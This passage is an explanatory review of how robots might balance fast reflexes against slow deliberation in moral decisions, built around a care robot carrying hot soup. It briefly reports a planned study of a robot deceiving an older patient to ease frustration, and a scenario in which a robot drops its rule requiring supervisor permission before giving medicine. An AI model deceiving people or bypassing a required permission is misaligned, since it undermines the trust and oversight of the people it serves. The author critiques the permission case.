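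These counts rest on generous assumptions. The agent uses each action at most once, the world does not change while it computes, and an "oracle" supplies the value of each outcome in one step. A real robot has to estimate the outcomes itself. If it uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events make others more or less likely, calculating exact probabilities is NP-hard in general. No known method is therefore fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Even approximating the probabilities with guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard in general, although some networks with a simple structure are manageable. If the robot can observe only part of its surroundings and plans over an unlimited future, the planning problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve every instance.

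Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This follows for a machine that has to find the best answer to every problem of these kinds, but it doesn't rule out a care robot choosing well between three manoeuvres. Stenseke himself notes that intractability may not matter for small inputs. His results mostly describe worst cases and exact solutions, whereas a particular ward may be much easier to predict.

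Tractability doesn't guarantee an answer in time either. The care robot can compare three single actions before the 0.81 s deadline, but comparing all 15 ordered combinations of them would take 1.5 s, even though this is a tiny problem by the standards of complexity theory. A robot can settle for a good answer instead of the best one, but as Stenseke points out, someone has to justify how far from the best it may be. A designer who makes the problem small by allowing only three manoeuvres has already made part of the moral decision.

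### Stopping with an answer

The consequence engine passes nothing to the controller until it has tested every action. At the speed of the e-puck experiments this takes 0.5 s, and by then it is too late for the care robot to brake gently. If the person steps out just after a round of simulations has started, the robot has to wait for the next round to finish. The first result that includes them then arrives almost 1 s after they step out, which is too late even for hard braking.

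An anytime algorithm avoids this because the robot can stop it at any moment and have a usable answer, which tends to improve with more time. A designer could make the consequence engine an anytime algorithm with a small change. The robot starts with its fast response as the current answer. Each time a simulation finishes, the robot compares the simulated action with the current answer and keeps the better one. At the deadline, it carries out the current answer.

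Suppose the care robot has six options and needs 0.1 s to simulate each. Expected harm is an invented score from 0 to 10 that covers both the patient and the person ahead.

| Time | Action just simulated | Expected harm | Best action still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | Brake hard | 5 | Brake hard |
| 0.2 s | Turn left | 7 | Brake hard |
| 0.3 s | Turn right | 6 | Brake hard |
| 0.4 s | Keep going | 9 | Brake hard |
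| 0.5 s | Brake hard and tilt the tray back | 3 | Brake hard and tilt the tray back |
| 0.6 s | Brake gently | 1 | Brake hard and tilt the tray back |

If the robot has to stop deliberating after 0.1 or 0.3 s, its best answer is to brake hard, with an expected harm of 5. After 0.6 s it can reduce this to 3 by tilting the tray. Gentle braking would do the least harm, but the robot discovers this 0.17 s too late to use it. If it had simulated gentle braking first, it would have had the best answer after 0.1 s, and the patient would be less likely to suffer a burn, even with the same options and scores.

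The order matters even more when the list is longer. Eight simulations fit into 0.81 s, so the robot never simulates a ninth option, however good it is. If the options that protect the seated patient always come last, the patient bears the risk whenever time is short. This can happen even if the program doesn't give the patient's safety a lower weight. A log of the robot's decisions should therefore include the options it didn't reach.

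A sensible default is to simulate the options with the earliest deadlines first, so gentle braking comes first. Starting with the actions that the fast process values most would often find a good answer sooner, but old habits would determine what the robot considers. A random order would at least avoid neglecting the same person every time.

The robot could also run a rough simulation of every option before simulating any in detail. At 0.02 s each, all six would take 0.12 s, which leaves time for three detailed simulations before the deadline for gentle braking. This helps only if the rough simulation includes the soup. If it models only the distance to the person ahead, hard braking looks at least as good as gentle braking, and the robot may not simulate gentle braking in detail until it is too late.

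Reasoning from duties is harder to interrupt, because a reason that comes up late can overturn an earlier conclusion. One solution is to apply the duties in order of priority, removing the actions that violate each one unless none would remain. The duty not to hit the person ahead might come first and leave hard braking, hard braking with the tray tilted, and gentle braking. The duty not to scald the patient would then remove plain hard braking. If time ran out before this second step, the robot would still avoid the person ahead, but it might choose plain hard braking and spill the soup.

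## Deciding when to deliberate

Even if the care robot can interrupt deliberation at any moment, its meta-controller still has to decide whether to start. Kennedy describes such a system as having an object level, which monitors and controls events in the surroundings, and a meta-level, which monitors and controls the object level's information processing. In the soup case, the object level proposes braking hard, and the meta-level either accepts this or takes time to look for a better option.

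The meta-controller has to be quick because it shares the 0.81 s with everything else. If it reasoned carefully about whether to reason, the robot would need another controller to decide how long that should take, and that controller would raise the same problem. A designer can end this regress with a very simple test, such as comparing two stored numbers.

### When a better answer is worth the delay

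Ideally, the robot deliberates if the expected reduction in harm is greater than the cost of delay:

*H*(fast) − *H*(deliberate) > *c* × *t*

*H*(fast) is the expected harm of the fast response, and *H*(deliberate) is the expected harm of whatever the robot chooses after deliberating. Deliberation takes time *t*, and each unit of delay adds harm *c*.

Suppose the care robot can only brake hard or turn, and its fast response is to brake hard. The scores are again invented. Hard braking has a 0.3 chance of causing a scald, which counts as 10 units of harm, so its expected harm is 3. Turning could cause a fall, which counts as 40 units. Five times in six, the probability of a fall is only 0.02, but one time in six it is 0.20, for example because the person is about to step the same way. The fast process can't distinguish these situations, but a 0.3 s simulation can.

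| What the simulation shows | Probability | Better action | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fall is unlikely (0.02) | 5/6 | Turn | 0.8 |
| A fall is more likely (0.20) | 1/6 | Brake hard | 3 |

The expected harm after simulating is 5/6 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 3 = 1.17, so simulating reduces expected harm by 1.83 before counting the delay. If each 0.1 s of delay carries a penalty of 0.5 units, the total penalty is 1.5 and the simulation is worth running. At 0.7 units per 0.1 s, the total is 2.1 and the robot should brake at once. The break-even penalty is 0.61 units per 0.1 s.

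With a delay penalty of 0.5, a gain of 1.83 offsets a total delay of 0.367 s. The meta-controller therefore has only 0.067 s to decide whether to deliberate before the delay cancels the whole gain. The simulation also has to be reliable. If it is wrong one time in ten, the gain falls to 1.57, which barely offsets the delay.

The calculation compares deliberating with the fast response, which may not be the best action available without deliberating. Turning without a simulation has an expected harm of 5/6 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 8 = 2, which is lower than for hard braking. Compared with an immediate turn, the simulation reduces expected harm by only 0.83, which is less than the harm from delay in either case. A designer who cares only about average harm should therefore make turning the fast response. But a designer might also forbid the robot to turn unchecked, because one person in six would face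 a 20% risk of a serious fall. The simulation's benefit would then be 1.83, as first calculated.

The loss from delay is harder to estimate than it looks from the formula. If the person stands still, the robot can start braking 0.3 s later and still stop in time. Delay matters because the person may walk towards the robot, which cuts the deadline to 0.38 s, and because a later turn has to be sharper. The loss also jumps whenever an option disappears. If the robot could also brake gently, a simulation started at 0.1 s would finish just before the 0.43 s deadline for gentle braking, but one started at 0.2 s would finish too late.

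The robot can't work out these probabilities during the emergency, since that would itself be deliberation. A designer can estimate the gain in advance for each kind of situation, but the robot then has to recognise which kind it is in.

### Signals that more thought might help

Novelty is one possible signal for starting deliberation, and LIDA uses it. A simple way to measure novelty is to count past cases. *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) describes a navigation program in which a location stays unfamiliar until the system has acted there more than 200 times. In a familiar corridor, the robot could learn nothing about the soup from such a count, and new curtains might make it deliberate unnecessarily.

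Low confidence is a useful signal to deliberate only if the fast process is less confident when it is wrong, and often it isn't. IBM's *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?* points out that language models can sound confident even when a task is beyond their ability. If the care robot deliberates only when its confidence is below 0.9, it never checks the mistakes it makes at 0.95.

The robot could instead compare several fast responses and deliberate if they differ. For example, a hand-written reflex might produce hard braking while a copied model produces gentle braking. This works best if the responses have different sources, because two models that learned from the same linen runs are likely to make the same mistake. The responses may also differ only trivially, such as braking at 1.9 or 2.0 m/s².

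High stakes are a good reason to deliberate, but almost every encounter on a hospital ward could injure someone, so a robot that always deliberated when the stakes were high would rarely use its fast response. Emergencies are a further problem because they usually combine high stakes with little time. The robot also needs to recognise what is at stake, which here means detecting the soup and the patient next to it.

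Knowing how much time is left lets a robot judge whether it can finish deliberating, but not whether deliberating will help. The robot can also misjudge the time left. If it assumes it has 0.81 s, it may start a half-second simulation when only 0.38 s remain because the person is walking towards it.

A confidently wrong response can pass all of these checks. Suppose the robot learned to brake hard on its linen runs and still does so when carrying soup, with a confidence of 0.97, and its reflex is also to brake hard. The corridor is familiar and there is enough time to deliberate, but nothing triggers deliberation. The check on stakes would do so only if the robot had a detector for hot liquid near people. The meta-controller therefore needs at least one trigger that doesn't depend on the fast process's confidence score.

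Some evidence suggests that combining several signals works better than using confidence alone. *Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that decides whether a language model should answer a question quickly or reason first, based on how well the information supports a conclusion, how many fields of knowledge and affected parties are involved, and how uncertain the model is. On questions that included insurance claims and medical cases, it reached 81.4% accuracy, compared with 75.1% for confidence alone. It still sent 4.5% of questions to the fast route when they needed slow reasoning, in some cases because the difficulty only became apparent after reasoning began.

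These results come from a preprint by unaffiliated researchers and need independent confirmation. The rule for adjusting the program's threshold is also backwards as printed, because it sends more questions to the fast route when slow reasoning has been more accurate.

### SOFAI

Grady Booch, Francesca Rossi and colleagues introduced SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI) in 2021. It has one or more fast solvers that rely on past experience, slow solvers that reason about the problem, and a separate meta-controller. A fast solver always answers first, and the meta-controller then decides whether to call a slow solver.

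In *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe how a meta-controller decides whether to accept the fast solver's answer. It first calculates its trust in the solver, which is the lower of the solver's confidence and the proportion of the solver's past moves that broke no constraint. It accepts the fast answer if trust is higher than a risk-aversion setting between 0 and 1 and the task is going about as well as usual.

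Otherwise, it makes a slower check. It divides the time the slow solver is likely to need by the time left, and accepts the fast answer if the result is more than 1. If there is enough time, it calls the slow solver when the expected gain in reward is at least as large as this ratio, after an adjustment based on past performance. It also occasionally chooses at random, so that it keeps learning about both solvers.

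Including the track record in the trust score is sensible because a solver that is often wrong can't get a high score through confidence alone. But the record is an average over all situations. If the care robot's fast response has been right 98% of the time on tasks that mostly involved linen, its trust score for a task with soup is still 0.97, and the meta-controller will consider deliberating only if risk aversion is at least that high.

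Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues tested SOFAI on ten randomly generated grids. The system had to reach a goal without knowing its location or which moves and cells carried penalties. It lost 4 points for each move and 50 for each broken constraint, and gained 10 for reaching the goal. One move in ten went astray. The slow solver weighed its options by switching attention between reaching the goal and respecting the constraints. The table gives averages over 500 routes per grid, for a fast solver that moved at random a quarter of the time.

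| System | Computing time per route | Total reward | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | 1.3 ms | −453 | 12.2 |
| Slow solver alone | 236 ms | −208 | 11.5 |
| SOFAI | 70 ms | −122 | 9.4 |

SOFAI did better than the slow solver and took less than a third as long, although results varied greatly between routes. Raising risk aversion from 0 to 1 increased the slow solver's share of moves from 22% to 34% and cut the average number of broken constraints from 1.75 to 0.94 per route.

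The system also came to rely less on slow reasoning. In Ganapini and colleagues' earlier experiment, the slow solver made most of the moves at first, but after about 450 routes the fast solver made more. The fast solver had improved by learning from routes that the slow solver helped find, but it still performed poorly on its own.

A constraint in these grids could stand for a moral rule, but the experiments include no moral decisions. The grid stays the same while the system thinks, so delay uses up time without making anything more dangerous. The published procedure also gives time little weight. Its penalty for deliberating is at most 1, whereas the penalty for breaking a single constraint is 50. With the harm scores from the soup case, the robot would run a 0.3 s simulation with only 0.31 s left, because the penalty of 0.97 is less than the gain of 1.83. In practice, the time left therefore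 works more like a cut-off than a gradually rising penalty.

A later version handles confident mistakes better. *A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring* (2024) uses a language model as the fast solver for a puzzle in which connected points must have different colours. The meta-controller checks the answer itself, sends the language model a description of any errors and lets it try again. It calls the slow solver only after a set number of failures. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that earlier systems of this type mostly just chose between their solvers.

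A program can check a colouring quickly because it only has to compare the colours of connected points. Moral decisions seldom have a test like this. The care robot can calculate whether it will stop before reaching the person, but no equally simple calculation shows whether it is right to put the patient at risk.

### Learning when to follow rules

In *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2023) present a system that learns how much weight to give moral rules and cost–benefit reasoning. It learns about ways of deciding, whereas a robot would usually learn about actions such as braking.

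A simple version could store a value for each strategy and update it with the usual learning rule. Suppose the care robot gives "follow the rules" a value of 0.5 and uses a learning rate of 0.1. It obeys a rule against steering towards people and brakes instead, which spills hot soup and scalds a patient. This outcome scores −1, so the value falls to 0.35. When another patient later refuses their medicine, the robot is less inclined to follow rules about consent, even though the accident had nothing to do with consent. Learning about strategies lets a robot apply a lesson widely, but this is harmful if the lesson holds only in situations like the first one.

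People do seem to learn in this way. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2026) report four experiments with 2,328 people. Each participant faced 13 realistic dilemmas and saw the consequences of each decision before making the next. Participants gradually moved towards whichever strategy had led to better outcomes, and many learned about the strategies in general instead of about particular actions. In an early version of the work, *Learning from Consequences Shapes Reliance on Moral Rules vs. Cost-Benefit Reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and colleagues (2023) found that the effect carried over to a questionnaire on utilitarian attitudes.

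A follow-up, *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* (Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, 2025), examined whether people also consider why an outcome occurred. In the study, 130 people made 125 decisions about a runaway wagon carrying pathogens. They could send it towards a reservoir, where it might give 100 people a disease that kills about 2% of those infected, or onto a closed track, where it might kill a colleague. In 30% of rounds, a computer error sent the wagon onto the track they hadn't chosen.

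When the computer had worked, people repeated their choice 90.2% of the time after a good outcome and 87.0% after a bad one. When it had made an error, the figures were 88.6% and 88.7%. As in Lockwood and colleagues' experiment with electric shocks, the rare cases distinguish the two kinds of learning, because only a model-based learner takes the error into account. The results suggest a mix of model-free and model-based learning, but the differences are small. A care robot would need model-based learning to avoid attributing spilled soup to its strategy when the cause was a visitor bumping into it.

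Maier and colleagues' architecture doesn't determine when a robot should take more time, since both rules and cost–benefit reasoning can be fast or slow. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to addressing that question, with a non-moral experiment on 140 students. In each round, students saw one of two pairs of spaceships and had 1.5 seconds to choose a ship. One ship in each pair flew to a red planet and the other to a purple one, and the planets' rewards changed slowly. Students who planned could apply what they had learned with one pair to the other, but those who only repeated rewarded choices could not.

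For one group of students, the pair changed in 80% of the early rounds, which made planning more useful, while for the other it changed in only 20%. Nobody told the students about this difference, but the first group planned moderately more in a later phase that was identical for both groups. A meta-controller could similarly learn to deliberate more on a crowded ward than in an empty corridor, provided it received feedback as often as the students did.

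### Thinking while the world moves on

So far, the robot has either accepted its fast response or waited for the slow one. It can also run both processes at once. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this with language models in three games that continue while the models think. In Freeway, the player crosses a road with moving cars. In Snake, a growing snake has to reach food without hitting anything, and in Overcooked, two cooks make soup together.

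Wen and colleagues measured time in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model produces. The game advanced after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the model had chosen a move. In Freeway and Snake, if the model hadn't chosen, its player kept going in the same direction. If the care robot did the same, it would drive into the person, so its default has to be a fast response.

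The AgileThinker system has a planning model that reasons continuously and a reactive model that chooses each move. The reactive model runs only in the last part of each step. It receives the latest state of the game and whatever the planner has written so far. In one game of Snake, the planner was still analysing an old position but had already found that the nearest food led into a trap. The reactive model used this to head for safer food.

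As the games became harder, the average score of the reactive model alone fell from 0.89 to 0.15, while that of AgileThinker, which uses both a reactive model and a planner, fell from 0.88 to 0.50. When the games sped up, the planner's score alone fell from 0.92 to 0.05, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. AgileThinker also performed best in all three games when Wen and colleagues measured real time instead of tokens.

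But each step in the real-time test lasted six minutes. The models produced a token about every 0.047 s, so a care robot would get about 17 tokens before its 0.81 s deadline. That isn't enough to reason about the soup after the person steps out. The planner could still reason in advance. While the robot crosses the ward, the planner could record that a patient is sitting close to the soup and that gentle braking would be safer. If someone then stepped out, the fast process could use this record at once, and the meta-controller would no longer have to fit in a 0.3 s simulation.

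AgileThinker gives the reactive model a fixed part of each step. The best amount varied by game, from about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens out of 8,000. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a single language model to decide when to think and when to act. The model receives new observations while it is reasoning, so it can revise its decision. Training starts with slow games and gradually speeds them up.

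The model was tested on a task it had not trained on, in which a frog has to cross a busy road and return. The table shows the results at the highest speed, with 50 tokens per step.

| Agent | Succeeded | Made a wrong move | Acted too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without time pressure | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed limit on thinking per move | 24.2% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Trained to choose when to think | 69.3% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

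The fixed limit eliminated delays but caused reasoning errors, while the trained agent reduced both. At the slowest speed, however, the fixed limit succeeded slightly more often (97.2% versus 94.6%). A designer who knows the robot will always have plenty of time may not need a learned meta-controller.

On new tasks, the trained agent earned 83% of the possible reward on average, compared with 18% for a version of AgileThinker. That version used a model that had never trained under time pressure, so the difference doesn't show that one model is better than two. Real-time training alone accounted for most of the improvement in Snake.

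Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires control over how fast the surroundings change, which nobody has in the physical world. A designer could train the robot in a slowed-down simulation of a ward, but would then have to show that the timing it learned carries over to a real ward. The stakes are also higher there, since a delay could harm a patient, while a frog that thinks for too long only loses a game.

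### Learning without hurting patients

All of these systems learn from frequent, low-stakes feedback. Even at its highest risk-aversion setting, SOFAI broke about 470 constraints over 500 routes on each grid. A hospital could not let a robot make that many mistakes while learning. If the care robot has 20 encounters a day and its fast response injures a patient in one of every 1,000, it gets feedback from an injury only once every 50 days on average.

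The robot also has trouble learning from the times when it does not deliberate. If it accepts the fast response and nothing goes wrong, it does not learn whether deliberating would have produced a safer choice. SOFAI addresses this by solving earlier problems again with only the slow solver, comparing the results with what it did, and adjusting how readily it calls the slow solver in future.

The care robot could do the same while it recharges. It could replay the day's encounters in simulation, including those in which nobody got hurt, and update its estimate of how much deliberation helps in each kind of situation. This would provide 20 lessons a day without any injuries. But the replay would omit anything missing from the robot's model of the ward, such as the soup.

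Nurses could correct the robot when they see it make a dangerous choice, even if no harm resulted. *Moral decision making on the fly* describes two experiments in which people learned unfamiliar moral rules from corrective feedback, and Dargasz's simulated agent learned its duties from a judge in much the same way. A correction can also give the reason, for instance that the robot should not have braked hard next to a patient. But nurses can only correct what they see, and they are more likely to notice a late delivery than soup that almost spilled.

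The robot could record near misses itself, such as how close the soup came to the rim or how far from the person the robot stopped. Near misses are much more common than injuries, but someone has to decide what to measure. UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026) summarises research by Lieder suggesting that what people learn from moral decisions depends on which consequences they pay attention to. A robot that records only collisions and delivery times could learn that deliberating about the soup only delays the delivery.

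## Resolving conflicts between the fast and the deliberate answer

When the care robot does deliberate, its fast and deliberate answers may differ. Suppose its fast response to the frail person is to brake hard, but after 0.4 s its planner recommends turning instead. With the same invented harm scores, hard braking has an expected harm of 3, because it may scald the patient. The planner has found that the frail person is unlikely to step the same way as the robot, so turning has an expected harm of only 0.8. But if a turn has to start at least 1 m from the person, the robot must choose to turn within 0.52 s, well before the 0.81 s deadline for hard braking.

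The designer has to decide in advance which answer the robot will carry out. The table shows what the robot would do under five possible rules.

| Rule | Planner finishes at 0.4 s | Planner is still running at 0.81 s | What the designer trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation overrides | Turns | Brakes hard | Deliberation, whenever it finishes |
| Fast process can only veto | Turns, unless the fast process objects | Has no action to carry out | The fast process to spot bad actions, deliberation to choose good ones |
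| Weighted combination | Turns if deliberation has over about 65% of the weight | Brakes hard | Both, to a degree |
| Fixed ban on steering towards people | Brakes hard | Brakes hard | Whoever wrote the ban |
| A human decides | Gets no reply in time | Gets no reply in time | The human |

### Override, veto and prohibition

A designer who lets deliberation override the fast response assumes that the planner is more reliable, and can work out how reliable it has to be. If the planner is wrong about the frail person, the probability of a fall is 0.20 instead of 0.02, and turning has an expected harm of 8. If the planner is right with probability *p*, the expected harm of turning is

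0.8*p* + 8(1 − *p*)

This is less than 3 only if *p* is above 0.69, so a planner that is right two times out of three should not override the brake here.

The override also has to come in time. If the planner recommends the turn at 0.7 s, the robot will start turning only 0.73 m from the person. That is too close to turn, though it can still brake. If the robot began braking at once, even an earlier switch can do harm. By the time a turn chosen at 0.4 s takes effect, the robot has slowed from 1.5 to 0.7 m/s and may have spilled the soup. If it has, turning adds the risk of a fall without preventing the burn. The planner should therefore compare turning with continuing to brake from the robot's current state, because its original comparison is out of date.

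A designer who trusts the fast process to recognise bad actions, but not to choose good ones, can limit it to a veto. In the soup case, it could reject driving on, but if the planner hasn't finished, the robot has no replacement action. An engineer would probably make the robot stop whenever this happens. That solves the problem, but it gives the fast process more than a veto, because rejecting an action before the planner has finished now makes the robot stop.

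Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing*, describe a veto that reasoning can overrule. Their robot architecture, DIARC, checks each planned action against a list of forbidden ones. If the action is on the list, the robot looks for a permitted alternative, which may require a new plan. It uses a "moral reasoner" only if it finds no alternative, to decide whether to perform the forbidden action anyway, for instance because not acting would be worse. The action stays on the list afterwards, so the exception applies only to that case.

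The order of these steps matters. If turning near people is on the list and hard braking is not, the care robot finds that braking is permitted and brakes. It never consults the moral reasoner, even though braking has nearly four times the expected harm of turning. The robot would consider the exception only if braking with hot soup were also on the list.

Other designers may want certain prohibitions to hold regardless of what either process recommends. The case for this is strongest when an action is almost never right. Suppose that deliberately pushing a patient is justified in one encounter out of 1,000, and the planner is right in 99% of encounters. It will then recommend about ten unjustified pushes for every justified one. A flat ban would prevent all ten, but it would also prevent the justified one.

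The soup case is less suitable for a ban because both options carry some risk. A ban on steering towards people would make the robot brake, while a ban on spilling hot liquid near patients would make it turn. With both bans, the robot has no permitted option. A ban also needs a threshold, since almost any movement on a ward could hurt someone. With a 5% limit on the risk of causing a fall, the robot can turn, but with a 1% limit it can't.

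### Asking a human

Passing the decision to a human makes sense if the human knows more than either process and can reply in time. No nurse could take in the scene and answer within 0.81 s, so the care robot needs another way to resolve the conflict in the soup case.

Even when a machine has plenty of time to consult a human, it may be unable to reach one. In an example from Scheutz and Malle, a care robot looks after a largely immobile patient at home and must get permission from a remote supervisor before giving any medicine. One morning the patient is in severe pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot knows that the drug would be harmless, but the connection is down. It has a duty to relieve the pain and a duty not to give medicine without permission, and it can't fulfil both.

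Scheutz and Malle suggest resolving the conflict with the principle that "ought" implies "can". If the robot can't obtain permission, it has no duty to obtain it. The robot may then also drop the ban on giving medicine without permission, and it records this reasoning for the supervisor. Dropping the ban doesn't follow from the principle, because the robot can obey the ban by withholding the painkiller. A better reason for an exception is that the drug is known to be safe, and a supervisor could approve that exception before the connection fails.

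### Weighing both answers in CLARION

The remaining rule in the table combines the two answers. Ron Sun's cognitive architecture CLARION has four subsystems, which handle actions, factual knowledge, motivation and metacognition. Each has an explicit top level that works with symbols and rules, and an implicit bottom level made of neural networks (Sun, 2024, *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*). *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026) describes how CLARION learns Q-values, the same kind of model-free value that the care robot stores for braking.

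According to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), the fast and deliberate levels run in the same cycle, and their outputs combine to determine the action. Sun contrasts this with the "default-intervention" view, in which the fast answer stands unless the slow process intervenes. In CLARION, explicit knowledge can correct, refine or replace an intuitive result, and intuition can activate explicit knowledge.

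The weighted sum from the footbridge example, which isn't taken from Sun, shows how a combination could work. Each action *a* gets the value

*V*(*a*) = *w* × *D*(*a*) + (1 − *w*) × *Q*(*a*)

where *D* is the deliberate value, *Q* the fast one and *w* the weight of deliberation. The robot's stored values are 0.8 for braking hard and 0.4 for turning. The planner's results are harm scores, so the designer has to convert them. If no harm counts as 1 and ten units of harm as 0, braking gets 0.70 and turning 0.92. Turning then wins if *w* is above 0.65.

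This threshold depends on how harm is converted to a score. A fall counts as 40 units of harm, so the designer could just as well assign 40 units a score of 0. Braking would then score 0.925 and turning 0.98, and turning would win only if *w* were above 0.88. The facts and the planner's ranking are the same, but if the planner's weight is 0.75, turning wins on the original scale and loses on this one. Anyone who combines values this way has to justify the scale as well as the weight.

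The robot also has to combine the values of whole actions, not the movements. If it made half the turn and braked half as hard, it could both hit the frail person and spill the soup.

Motives can resolve much of the conflict before the two levels choose an action. CLARION selects a goal based on which of its drives, such as achievement, affiliation and deference, are active. If achievement dominated in the care robot, its goal might be to deliver the soup, and both levels would then look for ways to do so. In *Two Models of Moral Judgment*, Bretz and Sun (2018) applied this emphasis on motivation to a computational model of human moral judgement. They compared it with an existing model in which emotion conflicts with reason, and reported that theirs explains both the data originally used to support the existing model and a wider range of findings.

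*A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) lists further CLARION models that researchers have validated with psychological data, including one of how performance declines under pressure. These results support CLARION as a model of people, but they don't show that a robot would choose well with it. Motivation, the part of CLARION most relevant to morality, may also be the least developed. According to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, CLARION's own published account describes its coverage of motivation as rudimentary.

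### Hare's argument for putting reasoning in charge

The philosopher R. M. Hare argued in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that reasoning should have authority over intuition. He distinguished an intuitive level, where people follow simple principles such as "don't lie", from a critical level, where they work out which principles to have.

Hare starts from the premise that people need simple principles because they lack time and information and tend to favour themselves. Only a being with unlimited knowledge and none of these weaknesses, which he calls an archangel, could reason out every case from scratch.

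His next premise is that principles simple enough to learn and apply quickly will sometimes conflict. For the care robot, "don't scald anyone" and "don't knock anyone down" conflict as soon as the person steps out.

He then argues that intuition can't settle such conflicts, because people's intuitions depend on their upbringing. A further intuition about which principle matters more would also depend on upbringing.

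Hare thought critical thinking could settle conflicts between everyday moral principles because it relies only on logic and facts, including facts about people's preferences. Anyone who makes a moral judgement has to accept the same judgement in all similar cases, including those where they would be the one hurt. Hare believed this requirement leads to whatever best satisfies the combined preferences of everyone affected. He concluded that critical thinking should both select the principles for everyday use and decide between them when they conflict.

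Hare's critics mainly doubt that critical thinking can work without intuitions. The care robot's planner can't, because someone had to decide that a fall counts as 40 units of harm and a scald as 10. If a designer chose those numbers by gut feeling, the planner replaces one intuition with another when it overrides the fast answer.

Reasoning under pressure can also be biased. Hare warned that people in such situations easily persuade themselves that their case is an exception, and he wanted them to do most of their critical thinking at leisure. A robot has no self-interest in the human sense, but a reward for punctual deliveries can bias its planner in a similar way.

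A planner can also override the fast response because of errors in its own estimates. Suppose it examines ten manoeuvres that all have a true expected harm of 3, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking manoeuvre will seem to have a harm of about 1.5 on average. The planner will override the fast response for an improvement that doesn't exist, and the more manoeuvres it examines, the larger the apparent improvement becomes. Requiring a clear margin before an override reduces this problem, as well as the needless switching that left Winfield's robot rescuing nobody.

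Hare's argument therefore gives more support to a planner that checks and revises the robot's reflexes overnight than to one that overrules them after 0.3 s of simulation. The soup case is still a real conflict between principles, and Hare holds that such conflicts need critical thinking. But the engineers can do much of that thinking before the robot enters the ward.

### When people accept a broken rule

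An override often means breaking a rule that usually works, so it helps to know when people accept this. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* reports an online study of the rule against jumping a queue. Of 407 participants, 301 passed an attention check. Participants read about people waiting in line, and the study used 25 situations, 12 at a deli, six at airport security and seven at a bathroom. The situations include a customer who has dropped a soup spoon and wants another, a diabetic who urgently needs sugar, a traveller whose flight leaves in 20 minutes, and someone who simply wants a sandwich.

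Participants judged whether it was acceptable to jump the queue in each situation. They rated how this would affect the queue-jumper, people at the front, middle and back of the queue, and everyone combined. They also answered a question about what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same.

The proportion of people who accepted queue-jumping varied by degrees from case to case, whereas simply applying the rule against it would have meant rejecting every case. A more refined rule, that you may go ahead if you aren't asking for the main service, didn't explain the pattern either. Verdicts were more closely related to the answer to "what if everyone did this?" than to any other rating. The effects on other people also mattered, but the rated benefit to the queue-jumper did not. Verdicts also differed by location, with the airport unlike the deli and the bathroom.

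The researchers conclude that people use fast thinking to follow rules and slow thinking to decide when to break them. Their evidence for the role of slow thinking is indirect, because they didn't measure or limit how long participants took. Half the participants rated the consequences before giving their verdicts, and the other half rated them afterwards. The order made no detectable difference in any of the 25 situations. The researchers suggest that people had already considered the consequences when they judged, but the result could also mean that the verdicts came quickly and that explicit thought about consequences added little.

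For the care robot, the study suggests that an override is easier to defend if it would be acceptable as a general policy. A policy of turning whenever the planner predicts less harm is harder to accept because frail people on a ward could no longer predict which way robots will go. Judging a policy this way takes time, but a designer can do it in advance. However, the study measured what people find acceptable in everyday queues, which may differ from what is right when someone could get burned.

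The researchers also built a formal model called a SEP-net, which could help a designer specify exceptions. It has variables for the scenario, its evaluation and the resulting preference. A direct link from scenario to preference represents a fast judgement, such as "never at the airport". A link that passes through the evaluations represents a slow one. In the care robot, "person ahead, carrying linen" could lead directly to braking, while "person ahead, carrying soup near a patient" would first require estimating the risks of a burn and a fall.

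People also seem to rely less on a general rule and more on effortful reasoning when more is at stake. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023) found this in *Resource rational moral judgment*, where they varied the stakes in two moral dilemmas.

### Letting moral emotions choose

Two deliberate answers can also conflict, because ethical theories differ. Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019), in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, proposed a robot that applies three frameworks: utilitarianism, Kant's ethics and W. D. Ross's list of duties, where a more important duty can outweigh a less important one. The robot uses each framework to identify an action, then chooses among those actions based on the situation and on moral emotions, both its own simulated ones and those of the people involved.

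The project, at Georgia Tech and Penn State, planned to study whether a robot should lose a game on purpose to a child, and whether it may deceive an older person who is learning to sort pills in order to reduce their frustration. The researchers intended to collect judgements from about 100 to 200 members of the public, and recommendations under each framework from ethics experts. The robot would then look for similar past cases. It would compute the strength of an emotion such as empathy as

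empathy = *a*(*β* − *θ*)

where *β* is how strongly the situation evokes empathy, *θ* is the robot's threshold and *a* is a scaling factor between 0 and 1. With values of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, empathy would be 0.4. An earlier component by Arkin's group, which they had tested in simulation, used guilt in a similar way to make a robot less likely to repeat something harmful.

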